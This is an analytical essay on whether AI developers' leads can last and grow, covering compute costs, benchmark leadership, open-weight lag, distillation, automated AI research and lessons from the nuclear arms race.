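Many of the methods in modern language models came from universities and small companies. Researchers working with Yoshua Bengio at the University of Montreal developed attention, the Transformer's central technique. The modern Transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments marks word order with a method from Zhuiyi Technology, a small company in Shenzhen, and keeps training stable with a method from the University of Edinburgh. Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's models use both methods. FlashAttention, which speeds up training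 by moving data around a chip more efficiently, came mainly from Stanford.

But Gundlach and colleagues count outsiders' contributions to the Transformer's final design as small, fixed savings. The two improvements whose value grew with scale came from Google's laboratories. Two cases are too few to show that large firms make the most important discoveries, and the Transformer depended on the work in Montreal. Still, the two cases fit the idea that large firms are better placed to find and exploit methods that work best at scale.

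Before ChatGPT came out in 2022, most AI laboratories published their findings about model design, but many have since stopped, according to Korinek and Vipra. Universities still publish, so the largest developers can read the universities' discoveries while keeping their own secret. In Cornwall, by contrast, Lean's report covered everybody's engines.

#### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best-known evidence that a developer can do well with less compute. It reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million, the figure Goldstein and Salib use in their comparison with GPT-4. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules.

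DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only the final training run, and nobody outside the company knows how much the other research and experiments cost. If final runs made up the same share of research compute spending at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, DeepSeek's total would be $25 million to $58 million, only about 1 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The true figure could be higher, because DeepSeek also paid for work on other models it released that year.

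DeepSeek also had the advantage of coming later, since V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4. Goldstein and Salib cite a trend in which the cost of matching a model halves every eight months. On that trend, any competent developer could have matched GPT-4 by then for about $16 million. DeepSeek did better than GPT-4 for about a third of that. This threefold improvement on the trend is impressive, but it is much smaller than the twentyfold improvement that the usual comparison suggests.

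The stronger evidence is that DeepSeek invented a form of attention that needs much less memory when a model is running. Moonshot AI later used it in its K2 model. A shortage of good chips gave DeepSeek an unusually strong reason to look for such savings, but once it published the method, companies with far more chips could use it too.

#### Staff who leave and compute for rent

Researchers take what they know with them when they leave. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, briefly had the top-rated model in March 2024. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its model was among the three highest rated. Korinek and Vipra take xAI's rise as a sign that newcomers can still reach the frontier if they are "willing to spend the requisite amounts".

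Staff also move to companies with more compute. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and paid the company $650 million for a licence to its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the smaller developers had realised that the market would support fewer and fewer developers as costs rose. Staff moves therefore spread ideas between companies but don't necessarily leave more companies at the frontier.

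A developer doesn't have to own its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. There is also plenty of compute outside the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half, though their share may rise.

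Renting lets a newcomer get compute without owning chips, but this helps only if it has rich backers. A company that wanted to match OpenAI's research compute in 2024 would have needed about $5 billion for that year, and it might have had to rent from its competitors. Anthropic buys compute from Amazon and Google, which also resell its models, according to Hindustan Times. SpaceX now supplies compute to both Anthropic and Google.

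### Where ideas become leading models

An idea can start at a firm with ample compute and still become a leading model elsewhere, as the Transformer did. Google's researchers introduced it, and Google had more than enough compute to exploit it, but the company was slow to see its potential. OpenAI, then a much smaller organisation, bet on large language models first and released GPT-1 in 2018. Korinek and Vipra write that both of Google's AI laboratories were surprised by how quickly such models improved.

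OpenAI needed large sums of money as well as good judgement to stay in front. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for compute, and by late 2024 Microsoft had provided nearly $14 billion. Anthropic and xAI also needed very large sums soon after they started. Ideas still come from many places, but only a few companies turn them into the best models, and all of those companies have billions of dollars to spend on compute. DeepSeek is a partial exception because it built an excellent model cheaply by frontier standards, though West estimates that Chinese models remain several months behind.

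A company with a large pool of compute can wait for other people's discoveries and apply them at a scale that their inventors can't afford, so it doesn't need to make most of the discoveries itself. This advantage weakens when two or three other companies have similar pools, as they do now.

Automating AI research could make compute more important at every stage of research. Today, a small group of gifted researchers can have an idea that a richer company missed. If AI systems did the research, a developer with more chips could run more researchers and more experiments, although the two would compete for the same chips. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that this kind of self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

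## Whether a lead in AI lasts and grows

Several developers now have enough compute to train a leading model, and they overtake one another every few months. One of them could gain a decisive strategic advantage only if its lead lasted much longer than a few months or became much more valuable in that time.

### What a three-month lead is worth

If capability doubles every *D* months, a developer with a lead of *L* months has this many times its rival's capability:

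2^(*L* / *D*)

If the doubling time is four months, a developer with a three-month lead is ahead of its rival by a factor of about 1.7, and that factor stays the same as long as both keep up the same pace. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lead stayed at three months, the factor would be 8.

| Doubling time | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
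| 2 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 11 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 128 |

The formula needs a measure of capability that can sensibly double. One such measure is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR, a research non-profit, collects this data. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used it to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through a company's service. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla estimated that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours and that open-weight models reach the same level about 4.4 months later. Mozilla put the doubling time for closed models at 5.5 months. Closed models therefore also led by a factor of about 1.7, and the best open-weight models could handle tasks of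 roughly five to seven hours. A lead of that size can win customers, but it seems far too small for one developer to dominate another.

Spillovers shorten the lead itself. Suppose the leader makes one month of progress every month. A follower working alone would make only 0.8 months of progress, but it also closes 5 per cent of the gap each month by copying. If the gap is *L* months, it changes each month by:

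0.2 − 0.05 × *L*

The gap stops changing at four months, when the follower gains as much by copying as it loses by being slower. A leader can therefore be faster every month without getting further ahead. If better security halved the rate of copying, the gap would settle at eight months.

If AI doubled the leader's pace but not the follower's, and copying still closed 5 per cent of the gap, the gap would grow towards 24 months of progress at the old pace, or a year at the leader's new pace. It would take more than a year to get halfway there, so the follower would have some time to automate its own research.

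### How often first place changes hands

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 more models took first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

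Counting each model's lead separately understates how long companies led, because some models lost first place to a newer model from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 before OpenAI's o1 replaced it, and the company led for 194 days in a row. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro led for 58 days before GPT-5 replaced it and led for another 61.

Some changes of leader are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts even slight increases in the score and recalculates old scores as it adds new tests. In one edition of the index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 155.1, just below an OpenAI model released two weeks earlier. In another edition, it scores 156.6 and is ahead.

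Which model leads can also depend on the test. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon the next day, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a week later, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 overtook Carbon on the Intelligence Index, which is run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. But Carbon was first and Fable 5.2 seventh on Arena, a site where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. Fable 5.2 came first in Arena's separate ranking for web development, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

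Predictions about which companies will stay ahead have also held up poorly. In spring 2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* described a race between OpenAI and Anthropic and called Google the most surprising failure, though it warned against counting Google out. By November, Google had the top three models on Arena. The lead is still changing hands among a very small group of companies, all of them American.

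### How far behind the followers are

Since 2023, every model to reach first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

Much of the other evidence compares open-weight models with closed ones. It shows how soon a capability becomes available to everyone, but it doesn't measure a lead over the nearest rival, which is usually another closed model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between each open-weight model's release and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 130 days, and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. The best open-weight model in December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind at its release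 and 93 days behind a month later. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so any estimate depends partly on when it is made.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones, averaged over every day from January to late May 2026. It resampled its benchmark data many times and treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This generous test gives an average lag of four months. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score gives six months.

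Two other estimates are longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on cybersecurity. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported the other estimate, for which the UK government's AI Security Institute compared leading Chinese models with earlier closed ones.

| Followers | Measured by | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
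| Best open-weight model, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| Best open-weight models, early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Open-weight models, by length of task | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Leading Chinese open-weight models, 2026 | AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months |
| Best open-weight model on cybersecurity | Barry | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap may be longer than most of these figures. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving the public scores.

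It is hard to tell whether followers are catching up. The AI Security Institute put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, so on its measure they are. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged three months between 2023 and October 2025 and four months afterwards, which suggests they are falling further behind. Mozilla calculated that open-weight models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That already looks doubtful, because in late 2026 Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, though Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

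A lag of a few months can cost a developer a lot of money. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, but closed providers took 96 per cent of model revenue there between May and September 2025. The figures come from different years and a single marketplace, but they suggest that followers can attract heavy use without earning much from it.

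### How quickly rivals can copy

Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, is one of the fastest ways to catch up. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during this campaign, MiniMax almost immediately moved half its traffic to the new model, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic κατηγορεί κινεζικά εργαστήρια για κλοπή δεδομένων* (2026). If that is right, copying can begin as soon as a model goes on sale. Some of the prompts asked Claude to explain its reasoning step by step, which gave the follower worked solutions as well as final answers.

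Leaders can make distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99 per cent. A cut of that size would reduce MiniMax's 13 million exchanges to between 130,000 and 1.3 million. Anthropic measured the reduction itself, and copying may not fall as much as the data does, because a follower may get most of the benefit from a few well-chosen exchanges. DeepSeek's alleged campaign involved only about 150,000 exchanges.

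Nobody outside these companies knows how much of China's progress depends on distillation. The disclosures by Anthropic and American agencies don't measure it, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their gains. Tom's Hardware reports an unattributed estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. If the lag does grow, the cause will be hard to identify, because the United States also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three weeks after Anthropic described its new defences and was only 64 days behind, but Moonshot AI may have collected the model's training data much earlier.

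Distillation also has limits. A follower can copy only a model it can access, and copying alone gives it little that the original lacked.

### Models the public has not seen

All these measurements start from the day a model becomes public, but a developer can use a model internally for months before then. Suppose developer A keeps each new model to itself for four months and developer B for one. If they release equally good models on the same day, the public sees a tie, but A is three months ahead. If B waits longer instead, A may appear to lead while it is actually behind.

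In the spring of 2026, for example, Anthropic's engineers could use its Mythos model for their own work, while outsiders could get it only for cybersecurity, according to Second Thoughts. Engineers at Google DeepMind, who reportedly preferred Claude to Google's own tools, had to use a weaker version of Claude. By November the difference had narrowed. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations and, on the same day, released Fable 5.2 to everyone. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with more safeguards.

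A model's release date is a poor guide to how long its developer has had it. A hidden lead matters most if the developer uses the unreleased model to do AI research, because rivals can't distil it or rent it for their own research.

### When user data feeds on itself

A lead can grow if being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. RAND's development flywheel, in which user data improves a product and so attracts more users, would work this way. In a theoretical model of this loop among competing AI developers, Zhang and Zhang (2026, *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*) found a threshold that depends on how well developers learn from new data and how fast old data loses its value. Similar developers can go on sharing the market below this threshold, but above it a small early advantage grows until one developer wins everything, even if nobody blocks newcomers or sells below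 cost.

Data from additional users makes a lead grow only if it adds more to the lead than is lost as older data goes out of date. Suppose, as a simplification, that one model is 10 per cent better than its rival. Each year, new data adds 30 per cent to this advantage, but half of the old advantage disappears. The advantage falls to 8 per cent after one year and 6.4 per cent after two. If the new data added 60 per cent instead, the advantage would rise to 11 per cent and then 12.1 per cent.

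Zhang and Zhang also describe how a leader that stops improving soon loses business, even if its model is as good as ever, because customers care how it compares with the alternatives. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

Their simulations confirm that the threshold exists in the model, but don't show which side of it real developers are on. The frequent changes of leader suggest that the data loop has been weak so far, which would make sense if developers now rely more on specially designed problems than on customers' chats. Agents could strengthen the loop, because an agent carrying out a long task produces a detailed record of what worked and what failed.

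Second Thoughts describes a more ordinary loop, in which early success brings investment, customers and talented staff, and these bring more success. It attributes OpenAI and Anthropic's strong position mainly to this loop, since AI tools could not speed up research much until recently. Technology companies have often benefited from such loops, but the loops break easily. Second Thoughts describes how OpenAI lacked focus during its three years in the lead, while Anthropic caught up and then overtook it.

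### When AI research feeds on itself

Automating AI research could create a stronger feedback loop, but that loop also has a threshold. As in Bostrom's models, progress speeds up only if AI systems get better at research faster than discoveries get harder to make.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each doubling doubles the useful research effort. If each doubling also makes the next one 1.5 times as hard, the second takes three months, the third about ten weeks, and so on. If it makes the next one 2.5 times as hard, the second takes five months and the third more than six, even though AI is doing all the work.

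In the accelerating case, imagine two developers on exactly the same path, with one three months ahead and no copying between them. A year after AI took over the leader's research, the leader would have about four times its rival's capability. After 15 months it would have 28 times. The lead would still be three months, so anyone who measured it only in months would see no change. (By the same arithmetic, capability would become infinite after 16 months, so the assumptions must fail before then.)

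The evidence from 2026 comes mainly from the developers. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

If AI took no time to do the 26 per cent of the work it leads, and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would take 74 per cent as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to halve the total time. The index is therefore compatible with another Anthropic finding, that it has not seen a sustained twofold acceleration. The speedup could exceed 1.35 if AI also sped up the work that people still lead.

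OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI did the measuring itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

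The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is very fast, but the last parts of the work may be the hardest to automate. These figures show that AI now does a substantial part of the research in at least one leading company, but not that each improvement makes the next one come sooner, which is required for the loop to pass its threshold.

### Whether scarce compute would limit the feedback

Automated researchers would still need chips to run their experiments. If a company had 100 times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for chips. This argument is common among people who doubt that AI research would accelerate very much. The usual reply is that better researchers would choose better experiments, learn more from small ones, and find ways to get more from each chip.

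Economists describe this kind of problem with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Zhang and Zhang use it for compute and data. They assume a value of 0.83, which means that each is worth less when the other is scarce. The same formula can describe researchers (*R*) and compute for experiments (*C*):

Research output = (0.5 × *C*^*p* + 0.5 × *R*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

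The elasticity is 1 / (1 − *p*). The next table shows how much faster research would go if compute for experiments stayed the same and only the number of researchers grew. The figures are illustrative, and the elasticity for research could differ from the one Zhang and Zhang assume for data.

| Number of researchers | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.83 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3.2 times faster | 2.8 | 1.8 |
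| 100 times as many | 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times as many | 32 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 2.0 |

Much of the dispute is about which column is most accurate. If there were 100 times as many researchers and the elasticity were 0.83, a doubling time of four months would fall to about 20 days, and a three-month lead would become a ratio of about 23. If the elasticity were 0.5, the doubling time would fall only to two months and the ratio would be 2.8. Neither calculation accounts for discoveries becoming harder to make.

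Chips are scarce at present. Second Thoughts reports that rental prices for four-year-old H100 chips have risen sharply after years of decline, and that Anthropic has had frequent outages and has tightened customers' usage limits. But it also estimates that leading developers cut the cost of a given level of capability tenfold each year, so the same number of chips can do more each year. It concludes that the shortage may slow progress but will not stop it. This seems reasonable, although much of the tenfold saving may have come from compute-heavy experiments.

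A compute limit would make it less likely that one developer would suddenly pull far ahead, but it would also make it harder for a follower with fewer chips to catch up by automating its own research. The large American developers have broadly similar amounts of compute, so the limit would probably keep them close together and leave most Chinese developers further behind.

### What short leads can show about automated research

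Leads in AI have been short over the past three years, which is good evidence of how long a lead lasts under the conditions of that period. People did most of the research, companies sold their best models fairly soon, and rivals could study and distil those models and hire the people who had made them. Under those conditions, a well-funded developer could usually catch up within months, and no leader turned first place into a permanent advantage.

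If AI did most of the research, some of these conditions would change. A company might earn more by keeping its best model for research than by selling it, and rivals would then have much less to copy. The record of short leads is weak evidence about that situation, because no developer has yet been in it. But the leading American developers are now only weeks or a few months apart, which is some reason to expect several companies to reach automated research at roughly the same time.

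Whether rivals would stay close depends heavily on how fast AI capability doubles. If the doubling time stayed near four months, a rival three months behind would still have more than half the leader's capability and could probably defend itself. If the doubling time fell to two weeks, a three-month lead would be about six doublings, making the leader more than 60 times as capable, and the rival might have no defence.

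## What the race for nuclear weapons shows

From 1945 to 1949, the United States had a weapon that no rival could match or defend against. No other lead in modern history has come so close to the kind people hope for or fear from AI. The American government built the atomic bomb in what it believed was a race against Germany, and then competed with the Soviet Union over hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, though in two of these three contests the rival it feared was hardly competing.

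### From a letter to an industry

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons, a process called fission. If each split atom releases enough new neutrons to split others, this creates a chain reaction and possibly a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet because of its military uses. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard by Katja Grace, credits him with predicting that such a bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing bombs.

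In early 1939 Szilard tried to stop other physicists from publishing on fission. A team in Paris published anyway, and by the end of April German officials had held a secret meeting on the subject and the war office had a project. That August, Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb.

The letter had little effect at first. For three years a badly run committee supervised the American work and spent about $15 million. In 1941 its head, Lyman Briggs, received a British report on how to build a uranium bomb and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. The serious effort, known as the Manhattan Project, began in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge.

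Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the cost of the American programme up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion (about $30 billion in 2016 dollars), equal to nine days of American war spending. The project employed 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, almost one in every thousand Americans, and about 500,000 in total.

Scientific work took only about 8 per cent of the money. About 80 per cent went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the two sites that produced the material for the bombs. A bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest, while plutonium has to be made in a reactor. Groves did not know which would work, so he pursued both, and he tried several methods of separating uranium at the same time. The two kinds of bomb were ready within days of each other.

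Poorer programmes had to choose between methods, and a wrong choice could delay them by years. German physicists measured the properties of graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work in a reactor. They relied instead on heavy water, most of which came from one plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. An AI developer with a lot of compute has the same advantage as Groves, because it can try several methods at once.

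### A race against a rival that had stopped

Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. Scientists in Germany had discovered fission, and the German government had taken an interest before Roosevelt's did. By Ord's account, Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the bomb. In April 1942, a German experimental reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American reactor did.

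But that year the German authorities decided against trying to build a bomb on an industrial scale. They did not expect to have one in time to affect the war, and Werner Heisenberg, their leading physicist, did not press the armaments minister, Albert Speer, for a huge programme. Small groups continued reactor research but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

The Allies knew very little about this, and Ord finds it puzzling that they spied so little on the programme they feared most. Their ignorance made them more aggressive. After the first American reactor started working in December 1942, some scientists worried that the Germans had been running one for years and might use its radioactive products to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 the Americans were studying which substances would make the best poison. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely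 to try it.

In November 1944 an American intelligence unit called the Alsos mission reached Strasbourg and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of the German project's senior physicists. The papers showed that Germany had no bomb and was still doing small reactor experiments. Groves wanted more proof, so the search went on until April 1945, when the mission found the last German reactor in a cave at Haigerloch.

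The Manhattan Project did not slow down. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that only one scientist left it on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come from Britain, sailed back on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote some 40 years later, he explains why he thought his colleagues had stayed. Many were curious whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

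Rotblat also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat may not have remembered such an old conversation exactly, but Groves himself testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the time he took over the project. By late 1944 the government had also spent more than half of the money. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Ord calls this a terrible reason for using the bomb, but it could easily keep a project going. The remaining cost was modest, and several influential people had found new uses for the bomb.

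Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. The essay *Are you really in a race?* treats the whole race as a mistake by brilliant, well-meaning people. Ord thinks racing was reasonable given what they knew, because otherwise Hitler alone might have had the bomb. Starting the race is easier to defend than failing to check whether Germany was still in it. But better information would not necessarily have slowed the race. Ord thinks that if the Germans had learned in 1942 how much the Americans were about to spend, they would very likely have expanded their own programme.

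### Four years with the only bomb

The United States' first gain from the bomb was probably an earlier end to the war with Japan. American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August, the same day the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Ord considers it unclear whether the Soviet attack alone would have been enough to make Japan surrender.

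Turning the monopoly into a lasting settlement was much harder. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, hoping to prevent an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill refused.

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, from uranium mining onwards, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. Each side was asking the other to take the larger risk, and the plan had effectively failed by the end of the year. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) quotes a study by Waqar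 Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, which found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical".

In June 1948 Soviet forces blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, although the United States still had the only atomic bombs. The Americans and British supplied more than two million people by air until the Soviets lifted the blockade in May 1949. During the crisis President Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Japan, to Britain, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The American monopoly did not prevent the blockade. It may have discouraged Soviet forces from shooting at the supply planes, but the Soviets had other reasons to avoid a war.

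The monopoly was also weaker than it looked. In mid-1948 the United States had about 50 bombs, all unassembled, and a team of 39 men needed two days to put one together. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Truman did not try this. The Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe, and 50 bombs might not have stopped it. So the United States gained a good deal of influence by finishing first, but nothing like a decisive strategic advantage.

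### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Only weeks earlier, the CIA had estimated that mid-1953 was the most likely date. American officials had made the opposite error with Germany, whose progress toward a bomb they overestimated.

Spying helped the Soviet Union end the American monopoly on nuclear weapons sooner. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, worked in the British programme and then at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. By October 1945 he had given the Soviets a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. They had already learned through espionage in 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium, an idea their own physicists had missed. Ord reports that spying is often estimated to have saved the Soviets one to two years, so the monopoly might otherwise have lasted five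 or six years. Uranium that Soviet troops found in Germany also brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year.

Even careful censorship could reveal secrets. In August 1945 the American government published a long report on the project, partly to set out which facts its scientists could discuss. The first edition included a sentence about a serious problem with reactors, which officials cut from the second. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and noticed the deletion. The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most valuable secret, that a bomb would work, so a government considering a programme no longer had to fear spending a fortune on something impossible.

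Later followers show how little a place in one race determined the next:

| Country | First fission bomb | First hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 or 1955 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 |

China tested an atomic bomb four years after France but overtook it to the hydrogen bomb.

### The hydrogen bomb

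A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to make light atoms fuse, which releases far more energy. In October 1949, soon after the Soviet test, a committee of scientific advisers chaired by Robert Oppenheimer considered whether the United States should make an all-out effort to build one. All eight members present advised against it.

They argued that the weapon's power had no obvious limit, so its main use would be to kill civilians on an enormous scale. They also argued that if the Soviets built one, American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Nobody yet knew how to make it work, although the committee gave a concentrated effort a better than even chance of success within five years. Six members thought the United States should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite all countries to renounce it, and noted that existing methods could probably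 detect a test by any country that broke the promise.

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb, such as the physicist Edward Teller, argued that the Soviets would build one anyway and that America could not accept second place. On 31 January 1950, Truman met with his advisers for about seven minutes, asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and decided to go ahead.

| Test | Date | Explosive power, in millions of tons of TNT |
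|---|---|---|
| First American hydrogen device | November 1952 | 10.4 |
| First Soviet device using fusion | August 1953 | 0.4 |
| First Soviet two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1955 | 1.6 |

The American lead in developing the hydrogen bomb was nine months if the Soviet test of 1953 counts, or three years if only the 1955 test does. The 1953 device got most of its power from fission, but it was small enough for an aircraft to carry, while the first American device was the size of a building.

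Andrei Sakharov, who began working on the Soviet bomb in 1948 and helped design it, later wrote that Stalin's government would have treated an American pause as either a trick or a sign of weakness. Herbert York, the first director of America's second weapons laboratory, argued in a 1976 book that the United States could still have waited safely. In November 1952 it tested a pure fission bomb slightly more powerful than the Soviet device of the following year, and it could have built a hydrogen bomb fairly quickly after a Soviet success. Both men may be right, since the United States might have lost little by waiting even if the Soviets had kept going. Truman's advisers argued mostly about whether the Soviets would stop, but how much the United States would lose if they didn't mattered at least as much.

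### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. A committee of American experts soon warned of a dangerous Soviet lead in missiles. Some official forecasts put the Soviet force at hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these overestimates by boasting that his factories turned out rockets like sausages.

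In September 1961, satellite photographs led American intelligence to cut its estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four. The United States was already ahead, but by 1967 it had deployed 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. That year the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

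The race then became more real. In 1962 Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly because he had so few that could reach America from Soviet territory. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* quotes Kennedy's estimate that the chance of the crisis ending in nuclear war was "1 in 3 to even". By about 1970 the Soviets had as many intercontinental missiles as the Americans.

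*Are you really in a race?* uses the German bomb and the missile gap to warn people working on AI against assuming that a rival is close behind. The warning is sensible, but the two cases are not typical of the whole period, because American officials underestimated their rivals as well as overestimating them. The Soviet atomic bomb arrived earlier than expected, and the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme was under way before Truman decided to pursue an American one.

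### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In the summer of 1942 Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen atoms fuse. Fusion would release more heat, and if that heat spread fast enough, the whole atmosphere could burn. Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk igniting the atmosphere.

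The physicists immediately did further calculations. The fire could spread only if the burning air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. They found that it would lose energy faster, and that Teller's first calculation had relied on very cautious assumptions. A fuller report by Teller and two colleagues in August 1946, a year after the first test, reached the same conclusion but still recommended more work.

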